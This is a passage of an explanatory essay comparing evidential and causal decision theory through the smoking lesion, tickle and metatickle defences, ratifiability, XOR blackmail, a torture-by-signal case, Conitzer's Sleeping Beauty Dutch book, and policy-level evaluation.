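EDT gives the bad result only if the agent is extremely confident that she will take the $1. Suppose that the chance of a ray is one in a billion. EDT then recommends the $1 only if she thinks the chance that she will take the $100 of her own accord is less than about nine in a billion. Above that, taking the $100 is not a strong enough sign of a ray to outweigh the extra $99. A defender of EDT can reasonably ask how anyone choosing between $1 and $100 would become so confident that she would take the $1. The critic can reply that a good theory should tell her to take the $100 even then. Carlsmith counts such cases as a problem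 for what he calls a naive formulation of EDT.

The chance that a cosmic ray will reverse her choice could lead the hitchhiker to pay. Suppose she is certain she has reached town, the driver is right 99% of the time, and she would need a $2,000 check-up if a ray reversed her choice. If she thinks she is more likely to refuse because of a ray than of her own accord, refusing is worth less than −$1,000, the value of paying, so she pays. She can foresee this in the desert and promise honestly. But a traveller who expects to refuse would take paying as evidence of a ray, so she would keep her money if she reached town, and the driver would almost always leave her behind.

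## The smoking lesion and the reply from self-knowledge

In the cosmic ray problem, an agent who expects to take $1 turns down $100 because taking the $100 would be a symptom of damage to her brain, even though turning it down does nothing to prevent the damage. Critics have long objected that EDT recommends this kind of choice, and their standard example is the smoking lesion, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Skyrms (1980).

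In this imaginary world, smoking doesn't cause lung cancer. Some people have an arterial lesion that makes them love smoking and also gives them a fatal lung cancer 99% of the time. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. An agent who can't observe or control whether she has the lesion must decide whether to smoke. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000.

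To apply EDT, we also need to know how strongly the lesion is connected with smoking. On the simplest assumption, everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does.

- Smoking: $1,000 + (0.01 × $1,000,000) = $11,000
- Abstaining: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

So under EDT, it seems she should abstain. A much weaker connection would be enough, since abstaining is better news whenever smokers are more than a tenth of a percentage point more likely than abstainers to have the lesion. Under CDT she should smoke, because smoking is worth an extra $1,000 whether or not she has the lesion.

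The figures are the same as in Newcomb's problem, but opinion is much less divided. Schwarz says in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* that almost everyone thinks it is wrong to advise abstaining. Gibbard and Harper argued that a rational agent must treat the two problems alike, so anyone who takes only one box should also give up smoking. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree because a follower of CDT would bind herself to take one box before the predictor makes its forecast, but would never bind herself not to smoke, since this wouldn't improve her chance of survival. The driver in Parfit's Hitchhiker is like the predictor in this respect, because the hitchhiker gets her ride if she binds herself to pay before he reads her face.

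### The tickle defence

Defenders of EDT usually reply that the calculation leaves out something the agent knows. If the lesion makes people smoke by making them want to, she can check whether she wants to. This is the "tickle defence", named after the imaginary tickle in the finger that tells a player what is in Newcomb's opaque box. It has three premises:

1. The lesion leads people to smoke only by giving them a desire to smoke.
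2. The agent knows whether she has this desire.
3. Once she knows this, whether she smokes is no further evidence about the lesion.

It follows that smoking is no longer bad news about cancer, so EDT tells her to smoke.

Suppose that 1,000 people in a population of 2,000 have the lesion. Of these, 950 crave cigarettes, as do 50 of the 1,000 people without the lesion. Among people with the craving, 90% smoke, compared with 10% of people without it. Whether or not they have the craving, people with the lesion are no more likely to smoke than people without the lesion who match them on craving. Everyone values smoking at $1,000.

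| | Average result for smokers | Average result for abstainers |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | $148,200 | $852,800 |
| People with the craving | $60,000 | $59,000 |
| People without the craving | $942,000 | $941,000 |

Smokers do far worse overall because most of them have the craving, and most people with the craving have the lesion. But an agent who knows whether she has the craving should compare herself only with people who match her in that respect, and among them smokers do $1,000 better.

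The traveller at the cash machine likewise compares herself only with others who have reached town. Her arrival screens off paying from being rescued, just as the craving screens off smoking from the lesion. Ignoring the overall comparison doesn't harm the smoker, because the lesion doesn't depend on what the smoker would do. But the driver's decision does depend on what the traveller would do, so the same reasoning that gives EDT the right answer about smoking leaves her without a ride.

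### From tickles to metatickles

An agent may not feel anything as definite as a craving, but Ellery Eells argued in the early 1980s that a rational agent always has something that serves the same purpose. Later writers call it a metatickle, a proposition T that describes the agent's own beliefs and desires. Eells's argument assumes that a common cause such as the lesion can make a rational person act only by giving her beliefs and desires that make the act seem best (quoted in Huttegger 2023, *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*).

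Khan sets out the next steps. Let A be the act and C the common cause. If C works only through her beliefs and desires, then once these are given, C makes no difference to how likely the act is:

P(A | T and C) = P(A | T and not C)

Probabilistic independence is symmetric, so T also screens off the act from C, and an agent who knows T learns nothing about the lesion from her choice. Eells also has to rule out the possibility that the lesion changes her decision rule. He says she believes that her training and the other causes of her rationality influence that rule far more than the lesion does.

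The argument also applies to Newcomb's problem. Whatever makes the agent's choice predictable must affect it through her beliefs and desires. If she already knows these, her choice gives her no further evidence about what is in the opaque box, and EDT recommends taking both boxes. Anyone who favours EDT because its followers leave with the million therefore has reason to hope that the defence sometimes fails.

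The reply from self-knowledge would also change the case of the blindfolded traveller, who authorised the payment because doing so was evidence that the driver had taken her. The driver was reading her beliefs and desires. If she knows all of these when she chooses, her choice gives her no further evidence about how he read her. EDT then recommends refusing, as CDT does, and she no longer gets the ride, even blindfolded.

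### Whether people know their own motives

The first premise fails if the lesion can affect behaviour without affecting desires. According to Schwarz, Bas van Fraassen suggested a gene that influences whether someone who intends to smoke goes on to do it. Even a person who knew all her desires would then learn something from lighting a cigarette. In *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), which includes a defence of the tickle argument, Ahmed replies that this person is really choosing whether to try to smoke. Trying is no evidence of the gene, so EDT recommends trying. Schwarz accepts this reply and is more worried about the second premise.

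Ahmed suggests that an agent couldn't apply a decision rule without full information about her beliefs and desires. Schwarz thinks this is confused. EDT requires her to choose the act with the highest expected utility given the beliefs and desires she actually has. She could do this every time without knowing what they are, just as people can speak grammatically without being able to state the rules of grammar.

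Ahmed also suggests that an agent unaware of her desire will discover it by deliberating, since she will notice herself deciding to smoke. Schwarz replies that the discovery comes too late if she is already certain that she will smoke, because she has then made up her mind and abstaining no longer has a defined news value. If she is only fairly confident, it comes too early, because learning that she will smoke is still bad news.

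Lewis accepted that the tickle defence works for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought decision theory should also advise partly rational people, who may be unable to tell how strong their desires are before they act. Huttegger answers that CDT is demanding too, since its followers have to identify and weigh all the relevant causal relationships. He thinks we should compare the best version of each theory. He also cites Robert Stalnaker's point that knowing one's own beliefs need not be conscious, because a person can have unconscious beliefs about her unconscious beliefs.

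This is a reasonable way to compare two ideals, but it doesn't help Lewis's smoker, who wants to know what to do when she can't tell why she is reaching for a cigarette.

### Whether the correlation would survive

Demski's forum post *Smoking Lesion Steelman* argues that the original problem is ill-posed. The problem assumes that people with the lesion smoke more than others. But if everyone follows EDT, and EDT recommends abstaining, then everyone abstains, with or without the lesion. The few who smoke by accident are no more likely than anyone else to have it. Smoking is therefore not evidence of the lesion, so EDT recommends smoking after all. This new recommendation is stable, because smoking still isn't evidence of the lesion once everyone smokes.

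The correlation could still exist among people who don't follow EDT, but someone who does would need a reason to think it also applies to her.

This objection doesn't apply to Parfit's Hitchhiker. Even if every traveller followed EDT, the driver would still spot 99 lies in 100, because he reads each face separately. His accuracy doesn't depend on some travellers paying and others refusing.

Ahmed reaches a similar conclusion about smoking without considering a population. Schwarz reconstructs the argument as follows. Suppose EDT recommends abstaining, and you know that smoking is worse news and that you would abstain only for that reason. If you abstain, you learn that you follow EDT, which isn't evidence about whether you have the gene. So smoking isn't worse news, which contradicts the assumption.

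Schwarz responds by describing the case in more detail. In his version, called Smoking Lesion 2, the gene gives people such a strong desire to smoke that they would rather smoke and get cancer than do neither. Everyone with the gene therefore smokes, including those who follow EDT. You don't have the gene, and you would much rather avoid cancer than smoke, but you don't know this about yourself. Abstaining would show that you don't have the gene, so EDT recommends it, whereas CDT recommends smoking.

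Ahmed's argument doesn't apply here, because you don't know what you want and so don't know that smoking is worse news by your own standards. Schwarz isn't completely sure that the story is coherent. If it is, he thinks it is a problem for EDT even if nobody is ever in such a situation.

### Robots that don't know what they want

*Smoking Lesion Steelman* offers another repair. (A steelman is the strongest version of an argument.) In its example, half of all robots love smoking and gain 10 units of utility from it. The other robots lose 1 unit if they smoke, and any robot loses 100 if it is destroyed. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers' serial numbers and destroys all of those robots, whether or not they smoke.

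Each robot chooses using its own utilities, but the part of it that holds its beliefs has no access to those utilities or to the calculation. A smoke-lover can therefore learn that it is one only by inference from what it does, which blocks the tickle defence. Robots also act at random on rare occasions, so neither action ever has probability zero.

Suppose the robots follow EDT. If all the smoke-lovers smoked and other robots smoked only by accident, smoking would be almost conclusive evidence of being a smoke-lover. A smoke-lover would value smoking at about −90 and abstaining at about 0, so it would abstain. But if all robots smoked only by accident, smoking would not be evidence of this. A smoke-lover would then value smoking at −40 and abstaining at −50, so it would smoke.

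The smoke-lovers settle somewhere in between. By a formula one reader gives in the comments, they smoke one and a half times as often as they would by accident alone. Smoking is then evidence that raises the probability that a robot is a smoke-lover from 50% to 60%, so smoking is worth 10 − 60 = −50, the same as abstaining. If smoke-lovers followed CDT, they would all smoke and be 10 units better off, and the hunter would destroy the same robots either way.

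Another commenter changes the payoffs to make the robots' ignorance a problem for CDT. In this version, robots don't mind being destroyed. A smoke-lover gains 10 from smoking if the hunter is going to destroy it, but loses 90 if it survives, because smoking makes it ill later. Other robots lose 100 by smoking. Since the hunter destroys every smoke-lover, each of them would gain by smoking. A smoke-lover that follows EDT treats smoking as proof that it is a smoke-lover, so it smokes. A smoke-lover that follows CDT values smoking at (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × −90) = −40, so it abstains. A third commenter thinks abstaining is right, given how little the robot knows.

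The second commenter thinks the real fault is in how the robots calculate. A smoke-lover considers the possibility that it doesn't love smoking, but evaluates that possibility with a smoke-lover's utilities. If it used the utilities it would have in each case, all the robots would do the same calculation, and their choices would reveal nothing about what they want. The post admits that the robots are badly designed and that its conclusion may depend on the details. But it suggests that people may be similarly ignorant of their own values, and if so, EDT can give them bad advice.

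Doubts about self-knowledge don't help the traveller in town. A smoker may need to know her own desires before EDT gives her good advice, and she may be unable to discover them. The traveller only has to notice that she is in town to conclude that she should refuse to pay.

### Ratifiability

The tickle defence leaves EDT's rule as it is, but Jeffrey also tried changing the rule. *Metatickles and Ratificationism* draws this distinction and calls his change a conservative revision. He proposed that an agent should choose a ratifiable act, which is one she would still prefer once she had finally decided on it.

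This relies on a difference between deciding and acting, since someone who has decided to take one box could still reach for both. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem has forecast the agent's final decision, so that a last-moment change would give no further evidence about box B. The news value of each act, given each decision, is as follows.

| | Takes only box B | Takes both boxes |
|---|---|---|
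| Has decided to take only box B | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| Has decided to take both boxes | $10,000 | $11,000 |

In Newcomb's problem, an agent who had decided to take only box B would be confident that it was full, and would then prefer to take both boxes. So taking both is the only ratifiable choice. The smoking lesion has the same payoffs, so smoking is the only ratifiable choice there, even for an agent who feels no craving.

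In town, the new rule makes no difference to the traveller, because refusing is better by $1,000 whatever she has decided. The rule matters if she is blindfolded. If she decided to authorise the payment, she would be 99% confident of being in town and would expect to gain $990 by refusing. Refusing is therefore the only ratifiable choice, and as with Eells's defence, she loses the ride she would have got under the original version of EDT.

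A further difficulty is that sometimes no option is ratifiable. In Death in Damascus, a problem from Gibbard and Harper, Death has an appointment with Tereza tomorrow and has predicted where she will be. She can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. In Khan's version, surviving is worth 10 to her and fleeing costs 1. If Death predicts correctly 99% of the time, the values are:

| | Stays in Damascus | Flees to Aleppo |
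|---|---|---|
| Has decided to stay | 0.1 | 8.9 |
| Has decided to flee | 9.9 | −0.9 |

Whatever she decides, she would rather do the other thing. Under the original version of EDT, she should not waste money on the journey, because staying after deciding to stay is worth 0.1 and fleeing after deciding to flee is worth −0.9. Under the revised version, neither option is acceptable. Khan notes that other problems, including some from Andy Egan's 2007 paper attacking CDT, have a similar structure. If Tereza could leave the choice to a chance device that sent her to Aleppo slightly less than half the time, using it would be ratifiable, but she may not have one.

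### Attempts to reconcile the two theories

Eells and Jeffrey relied on what an agent knows by the end of deliberation without explaining in detail how she comes to know it. Skyrms tried to fill this gap with a model in which the agent gradually becomes more confident that she will choose whichever act currently looks better. As her confidence grows, her choice becomes weaker evidence about the state of the world.

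In Newcomb's problem, an undecided agent starts by leaning towards one box. As her confidence grows, her choice makes less difference to the probability of finding the million. When that difference falls to a tenth of a percentage point, the evidence for taking one box is worth exactly the $1,000 she would give up, and her confidence stops growing. She is almost sure she will take one box but still has what Skyrms calls "nagging Eellsian doubts". If she starts out nearly certain she will take both, she ends up taking both. CDT rules out taking one box wherever she starts, so the model doesn't reconcile the two theories.

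Eells replied that an agent under pressure to act won't remain undecided. Huttegger objects that pressure to act isn't part of EDT, so adding it creates a new theory. In his own model, the correlation weakens as the agent learns about her own attitudes, whether or not she is becoming more certain of her choice. She therefore keeps thinking even when the two acts look equally good. As the correlation continues to weaken, taking both boxes starts to look better, and she ends up certain that she will take both.

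Huttegger limits this result to agents who act "with integrity", meaning that their choices depend only on their beliefs, their desires and the decision rule they accept. Someone who thinks the predictor knows things about how she chooses that she could never discover may find that the correlation never disappears, and may still take one box. Huttegger says she doesn't regard herself as a fully effective agent, but he doesn't call her irrational.

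Khan applied Huttegger's model to Death in Damascus and found that it no longer gives a single answer. If the correlation weakens in the most direct way, the result depends on two of Tereza's initial probabilities, that Death is in Aleppo given that she stays and that Death is in Aleppo given that she flees. She ends up staying if these add up to more than 0.9 and fleeing if they add up to less. For a predictor who is right 99% of the time, they are 0.01 and 0.99, which add up to 1, so she stays. Sophisticated causal theories instead recommend the chance device, and she would reach that answer only if the parts of her deliberation proceeded at exactly the right speeds. Khan concludes that the metatickle approach has so far failed to reconcile the two theories.

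Yudkowsky and Soares accept that Eells's defence and Jeffrey's procedure each give a version of EDT that recommends smoking. They still think the smoking lesion reveals a basic weakness in the theory, but they base their case against EDT on other problems, such as XOR blackmail, where neither reply helps.

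## XOR blackmail and the torture case

Soares and Fallenstein devised a problem in which EDT leads an agent to waste money even if the agent knows its own beliefs and desires perfectly. Later papers call this problem XOR blackmail. "XOR" stands for "exclusive or", meaning one or the other but not both.

### The message and the letter

In the original version, the agent is a computer program that trades on the stock market. Rumours are circulating about the head of a company in which it has invested. The program thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would force him to resign and cost it $150 million. A researcher with a reputation for honesty finds out whether there will be a scandal. Soares and Fallenstein also give her the program's source code, from which she can predict perfectly how it would respond to a message asking for $100 million. She sends the message in only two situations:

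- There is no scandal, and she predicts that the program will pay.
- There is a scandal, and she predicts that the program will not pay.

The message describes this procedure without revealing which situation has arisen. If the program pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million. If it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. The program therefore pays under EDT. Before the message arrived, its expected loss from a scandal was only $600,000.

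Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, use a version with a homeowner and smaller sums, which also appears in Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. The homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor learns whether the rumour is true, forecasts what she would do on receiving a certain letter, and sends it if and only if exactly one of these statements is true:

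1. She has no termites, and she is going to pay the predictor $1,000 on receiving the letter.
2. She has termites, and she is not going to pay on receiving the letter.

The letter sets out this condition. There are four possible combinations.

| | She would pay | She would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| No termites | Letter arrives, loses $1,000 | No letter, loses nothing |
| Termites | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter arrives, loses $1,000,000 |

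Once she has the letter, she can rule out the two combinations in which it doesn't arrive. Only one possibility then remains for each response:

- Paying: −$1,000
- Refusing: −$1,000,000

EDT therefore recommends paying. The homeowner hasn't checked under the floorboards for termites, so she can assign a nonzero probability to both paying and refusing, and both have a defined news value. This avoids the problem that an infallible driver caused in town, even though the predictor here is also infallible.

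Evidential decision theory also recommends paying if the predictor makes mistakes. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whether she would pay or refuse, and that before the letter she thought there was a 10% chance of termites. Given the letter, the chance of termites is about 0.1% if she pays and 92% if she refuses, so the expected value of paying is about −$2,100 and that of refusing is about −$917,000.

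In the original version, the case for paying depends more on the researcher's accuracy. If she were right only 99% of the time, a program that refused would put the chance of a scandal at just 28%, because scandals are so rare that most messages to refusers would be mistakes. Refusing would then carry an expected loss of about $43 million, which is better than paying $100 million. The program should pay only if the researcher's accuracy is above about 99.8%. The homeowner stands to lose a thousand times what the predictor demands, so she should pay even if its forecasts are barely better than chance.

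### Why paying prevents nothing

The homeowner either had termites or didn't before the predictor wrote to her, and neither paying nor refusing changes that. Whether or not she has them, paying would leave her with the same house and $1,000 less.

This makes "blackmail" a strange name for the problem. Ordinary blackmailers threaten to do something unless their victims pay, but the termite predictor makes no threat. Yudkowsky objects to the word for this reason in a wiki entry titled *termite dilemma*. Soares and Fallenstein describe another case that is closer to ordinary blackmail, in which a researcher releases a computer virus that will crash the market unless the program pays to deactivate it.

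The entry also explains how the predictor makes money. The predictor looks for homeowners who follow EDT, checks that their houses are free of termites, and writes to them. They pay, which makes the letter true. It can't make money this way from people who would refuse, because a letter to one of them would be false unless the house had termites. A letter to such a person is therefore a free and accurate warning to call an exterminator. Someone who would pay receives no letter if the house has termites, and so never gets this warning.

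Under CDT, the homeowner refuses. If p is her probability that she has termites, paying is worth −$1,000 − (p × $1,000,000) and refusing is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that she should refuse but dislike CDT's reasoning. Suppose she refuses, finds termites and asks what would have happened if she had paid. According to CDT, she would have received the same letter, still had termites and been $1,000 poorer. But that would make the letter false, even though the predictor never makes mistakes. They think the same flaw explains why CDT does badly in other problems with predictors.

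### Why self-knowledge doesn't help

The tickle defence saved the smoker because, once she knew about her craving, smoking told her nothing more about the lesion. The homeowner can know all her beliefs and desires and still learn something from her choice. Suppose that introspection makes her 99.9% confident that she will pay. Given the letter, she is also 99.9% confident that she has no termites. But if T is everything she knows about her own mind, and T leaves open even a small chance that she refuses, then:

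- P(termites | letter, T and pay) = 0
- P(termites | letter, T and refuse) = 1

T hasn't screened off anything. The letter connects termites directly with what she does, whatever her reasons for doing it.

Requiring her choice to be ratifiable doesn't help either. Once she has decided to pay, paying will cost her $1,000, but if she changes her mind and refuses, the letter can be true only if she has termites. Paying still looks better by $999,000, so it is ratifiable.

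These arguments depend on the letter being true of what she actually does. Suppose instead that the predictor can be wrong, and that it forecasts her response only from beliefs and desires that she knows as well as it does. If she knows these would lead it to forecast payment, she can infer from the letter that she has no termites. Refusing would then be evidence only that the forecast was wrong, so EDT would recommend keeping the money. Yudkowsky and Soares call it a trivial exercise to replace their infallible predictor with a fallible one. The calculations are easy to adapt, but the tickle defence may work again, depending on how the predictor makes its mistakes.

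In the infallible version, Yudkowsky and Soares see making a follower of EDT certain that she won't pay as the only way to stop her from paying. She then ignores the option of paying, just as an agent certain of taking $1 ignores the option of taking the $100. They cite James Joyce's objection that EDT can't be the correct theory of rational choice if it gives good results only when someone else has already found the best action and convinced the agent that she will take it.

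### Observations that remove news value and observations that create it

The homeowner and the hitchhiker both change their minds about paying after they observe something, but in opposite directions. Suppose 1,000 homeowners would pay on receiving the letter, 1,000 would refuse, and 10% of each group have termites.

| | With termites | Without termites | Average loss, whole group | Average loss, those with a letter |
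|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 who would pay | 100, no letter | 900, letter | $100,900 | $1,000 |
| 1,000 who would refuse | 100, letter | 900, no letter | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |

Termites are equally common in both groups. Before any letter arrives, a homeowner's disposition is no evidence about her house, and learning that she would pay is slightly bad news, because she will probably have to. The advantage of paying over refusing can be written much as it was for the hitchhiker:

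[P(no termites | pay) − P(no termites | refuse)] × $1,000,000 − P(letter | pay) × $1,000

Before the letter arrives, the expression in square brackets is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, and the result is −$900. After it arrives, the expression is 1 − 0 = 1, and the result is $999,000. For the hitchhiker, the corresponding expression fell from 0.98 in the desert to 0 in town.

| | Advantage of paying before the observation | Advantage of paying after it |
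|---|---|---|
| Hitchhiker, who sees that she is in town | $979,010 | −$1,000 |
| Homeowner, who receives the letter | −$900 | $999,000 |

The homeowner's disposition affects only whether she gets a letter, not whether her house has termites, whereas the hitchhiker's disposition affects whether the driver rescues her. The letter also depends on whether the house has termites, so once it arrives, the homeowner's disposition and the presence or absence of termites become evidence about each other.

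This often happens when one thing has two possible causes. Whether it rained last night may be no evidence about whether a neighbour left the sprinkler on. But if you find the lawn wet and learn that it didn't rain, you should suspect the sprinkler, even though rain has no effect on whether the sprinkler is on.

Both agents update correctly and then act against what they wanted beforehand. The hitchhiker would have given money to bind herself to pay, and the homeowner would have given up to $900 to bind herself to refuse. A critic who thinks the hitchhiker should pay and the homeowner should refuse can object in both cases that EDT evaluates acts only after updating on the observation. CDT avoids the mistake of paying in the termite case, but a hitchhiker who follows it is still left in the desert.

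### The torture case

Isaacs and Levinstein think XOR blackmail supports Lewis's charge that EDT is a theory for ostriches, but they consider their own case stronger because it needs no exotic predictor and the agent tampers directly with the signal from which he learns the news.

A man called John is the prisoner of a fiendish organisation. His captors toss a fair coin in private. If it lands heads, they will eventually free him unharmed, and if it lands tails, they will torture him. Before he learns his fate, they put him through two rounds of the following procedure:

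1. A light flashes. If the coin landed heads, it is green 90% of the time and red 10% of the time. If the coin landed tails, these percentages are reversed.
2. If the light is green, John has nothing to decide. If it is red, he can pay $1 to rig the device so that it is certain to flash red in any later round.
3. His captors erase his memory of the round.

Paying in the second round only wastes a dollar, since there is no later round. John is certain that he always makes the same choice when he sees a red light. He sees one now and doesn't know which round he is in.

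If John doesn't pay, the device is working normally, and the red light makes him 90% confident that he will be tortured. If he does pay, the lights must have been either red then red or green then red. If they were red then red, he learns nothing from the second light, because he rigged it, so his chance of being tortured is 90%. If they were green then red, the two lights cancel out, so the chance is 50%. He can't rule out green then red, so his confidence that he will be tortured is somewhere between 50% and 90%. Paying is therefore better news than not paying.

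The exact figure depends on how likely he thinks each sequence is. One way to work it out is to imagine 2,000 prisoners, half of whom face torture, and count every time one of them sees a red light.

| | Red lights seen by those facing torture | Red lights seen by those who will go free | Share belonging to those facing torture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone refuses to pay | 1,800 | 200 | 90% |
| Everyone pays | 1,890 | 290 | 86.7% |

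Rigging the device adds 90 red lights among the prisoners who face torture and 90 among those who don't, because 90 prisoners in each group see red who would otherwise have seen green in the second round. This makes a red light weaker evidence of torture, but the number of prisoners who face torture is 1,000 in both rows.

The drop from 90% to 86.7% is enough for John to pay. On these figures, a follower of EDT would pay whenever torture was worse for him than losing about $58, counting the second dollar he probably pays in the other round. Under CDT he keeps his money, because nothing he does can change how the coin landed. He also refuses under functional decision theory, because the coin doesn't depend on his decision procedure.

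Isaacs and Levinstein compare John with someone who gets migraines. A company predicts her migraines and warns her the day before each one. For an extra fee, it will also send false warnings at random, so that each warning is less alarming. Buying these would be absurd, and EDT doesn't recommend it, because she would have just as many migraines. But if a warning has just arrived, learning that she had already paid the fee would be good news. John pays now because paying is evidence that he paid before, and therefore that the red light in front of him may mean nothing.

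John also doesn't have the excuse that the agent in Optional Newcomb had. She paid her dollar to prevent a bad choice later, but no later decision depends on what John learns.

Knowing how he felt before choosing doesn't help John, because what matters is whether he actually rigged the device. Requiring his choice to be ratifiable might help. Suppose he has decided to pay and is confident that he did the same in any earlier round. Keeping his dollar at the last moment would then tell him little about what he did before. Isaacs and Levinstein accept that this requirement would plausibly change EDT's verdict, but they reject it because it sometimes rules out every option.

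The memory loss isn't essential either. Some philosophers regard forgetting as a failure of rationality, so Isaacs and Levinstein suggest a version with twins who are sure they will make the same choices. John also doesn't need to be completely certain that he always chooses the same way.

### Counting moments or counting lives

The calculation treats each red light as a separate piece of evidence. Some philosophers reject this because they accept what Michael Titelbaum calls the Relevance Limiting Thesis. The thesis separates facts about what the world is like, such as whether the coin landed tails, from facts about one's own place in it, such as whether it is now round one. According to the thesis, only evidence about what the world is like should change one's beliefs about what the world is like.

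On this view, when John sees a red light, the relevant evidence is only that he sees red at least once during the two rounds, which rules out only two green lights. Rigging the device doesn't change how many prisoners see red at least once, because only someone who has already seen red can rig it. Of the 1,000 who face torture, 990 see red at some point, as do 190 of the 1,000 who will go free. John's confidence that he will be tortured should therefore be 990/1,180, or about 84%, whether he pays or not. Paying then has no news value, so under EDT he should keep his dollar.

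Isaacs and Levinstein concede that their argument fails if the thesis is true. They first answer that most philosophers who work on the subject think the thesis is false, partly because of examples like the following. Suppose the captors replace each green flash with green, green, red, and each red flash with green, red, red. Seeing mostly green lights would still seem to be evidence of heads, and seeing mostly red lights evidence of tails. But John is now certain to see both colours, so according to the thesis, no flash gives him any evidence about the coin.

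They also change the case so that the thesis no longer matters, using a device of Titelbaum's. The captors toss a second fair coin. On one result, the first light is bright and the second dim, and on the other the order is reversed, so John can no longer have the same experience twice. If he sees a dim red light, he learns that he sees one at some point. This is a fact about what the world is like, so even supporters of the thesis must take it into account.

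- If he pays: P(tails | dim red) = 0.4725 / 0.545 ≈ 0.867
- If he doesn't pay: P(tails | dim red) = 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9

Counting red lights gives the same results. Isaacs and Levinstein say all the major views about such beliefs agree on these results, because John has two experiences whatever happens. The serious disagreements are about cases in which the number of experiences, or of people having them, varies between possibilities.

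### A set of bets that always loses

The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer had already used memory loss against EDT. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer 2015) describes a Dutch book, a set of bets that an agent would accept one by one but that together guarantee a loss. The agent, Beauty, wakes once on Monday and once on Tuesday, and on Tuesday she has forgotten Monday. One coin determines whether the room she wakes in on Monday is white or black. A second coin determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour.

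Before the experiment, Beauty can pay 20 for a bet that pays 42 if the second coin lands on "grey". Then, each time she wakes in a white or black room, she can pay 24 for a bet that pays 33 if that coin lands on "opposite". If she accepts every bet, her total is:

- Grey: 42 − 20 − 24 = −2
- Opposite: −20 + (2 × 33) − (2 × 24) = −2

The first bet is good, since its expected payout is 21. Now suppose she wakes in a white room. She thinks the chance that the coin landed on "opposite" is two-thirds, because three equally likely possibilities remain and two of them include a black room. The bet doesn't depend on the room's color, so accepting it in the white room is strong evidence that she also accepts it in a black one. Accepting gains her 9 twice if the coin landed on "opposite" and loses her 24 once if it landed on "grey".

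(2/3 × 18) − (1/3 × 24) = 4

Under EDT, she accepts. A follower of CDT considers only the current bet, which costs 24 and has an expected payout of 22, so she refuses.

Conitzer explains the mistake as a kind of selection bias. Beauty takes into account how she would bet in a black room, but being in a white room rules out waking in a black room on Monday and a grey one on Tuesday. That is the only case in which accepting the bet in a black room would lose money. As with the termite letter, an observation makes a choice look good by excluding the cases in which it goes badly.

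She could avoid the loss by insisting that her choice in a white room is no evidence about her choice in a black one. Conitzer finds this unreasonable. If we see Kim being kind to someone on her left, we also expect her to be kind to people on her right, unless we have reason to think the side matters.

Beauty loses even though the person offering the bets needs no information that she lacks. Conitzer also gives a version without memory loss, in which he replaces Beauty with two women who think alike and share a bank account. One wakes whenever Beauty would have woken in a white room, and the other whenever she would have woken in a black one. They lose 2 as well, though he admits that a sure loss shared between two people is weaker evidence of irrationality than a sure loss to one. He also doubts that his bets work against EDT where an act is evidence about something in the environment,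 such as a lesion or a prediction, so they don't bear directly on the hitchhiker.

### Replies on behalf of EDT

A defender of EDT can accept that the homeowner should pay. Among people who, like her, have received the letter, payers lose $1,000 and refusers lose $1,000,000. The hitchhiker kept her money because of the same kind of comparison, so this reply is at least consistent. It is harder to use for John, because among prisoners who see a red light at least once, payers are tortured just as often as refusers and are poorer. Paying looks better only if we count red lights instead of prisoners.

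A reader's comment on *anthropic uncertainty in the evidential blackmail problem* offers another reply. It treats blackmail as a violent attack and argues that any decision theory does badly against attackers who single out its followers. It adds that ransomware victims often pay and are glad they did. But paying a ransom can get the files back, whereas paying the termite predictor achieves nothing. The predictor also doesn't need to know which theory the homeowner follows, because it sends the letter to a homeowner without termites if and only if she would pay.

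Treutlein (2017), in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail*, suggests that an agent facing a predictor may not know whether she is the real agent or a simulation used to forecast her choice. Because she doesn't know which she is, her reasoning becomes "more updateless". This could help the homeowner. For example, suppose the predictor makes its forecast by showing the letter to an exact model of her that cares about her money. The model sees the letter whether or not the house has termites, so the homeowner can rule out less when she sees it.

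Whether this is enough to stop her from paying depends on the rule that divided opinion about John. Suppose 100 of 1,000 houses have termites. If all the owners would refuse, 1,000 models and 100 real owners see the letter, and 200 of these 1,100 (18%) belong to houses with termites. If they would all pay, 1,000 models and 900 real owners see it, and 100 of these 1,900 (5%) belong to houses with termites. By this count, refusing is still bad news, so she should pay. But under the Relevance Limiting Thesis, she learns nothing from the letter, because someone sees it in every case. Her chance of having termites is then 10% whatever she does, so she should refuse.

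EDT would therefore do better in both John's case and this one if its followers accepted the thesis. But it seems odd to choose a view about what the world is like because it fits a view about how to act. The online essay *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* defends combining EDT with rules that let evidence about one's own position change one's beliefs about the world, even though this combination can give confusing results in decision problems. Giving up those rules wouldn't protect EDT from the version of John's case with bright and dim lights, or from Conitzer's bets, because the rival rules give the same probabilities in both.

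## Choosing policies instead of actions

In the desert, a hitchhiker who follows EDT would spend up to $979,010 to make sure she pays in town, and a homeowner who follows it would spend up to $900 to make sure she ignores the termite letter. Under the usual repair to EDT, both save the expense and simply act as they would have bound themselves to act. In *Can you control the past*, Carlsmith imagines strapping a bomb to his arm that will go off in the city if he doesn't pay the driver. If he would be willing to do that, he asks, why not skip the bomb and just pay? He might not have a bomb with him, but he can use the skill of keeping a commitment anywhere.

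### Ranking policies by earlier probabilities

A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each observation the agent might make. The traveller has only one choice that matters, so her two policies are to pay if she finds herself in town or to refuse. Under updateless evaluation, she ranks these using the probabilities she held before the observation and keeps to the better one afterwards. For a policy π and an observation x, the policy's values under the ordinary and repaired versions of EDT are as follows.

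- Ordinary EDT: Σ P(o | x, π) × U(o)
- Policy-level EDT: Σ P(o | π) × U(o)

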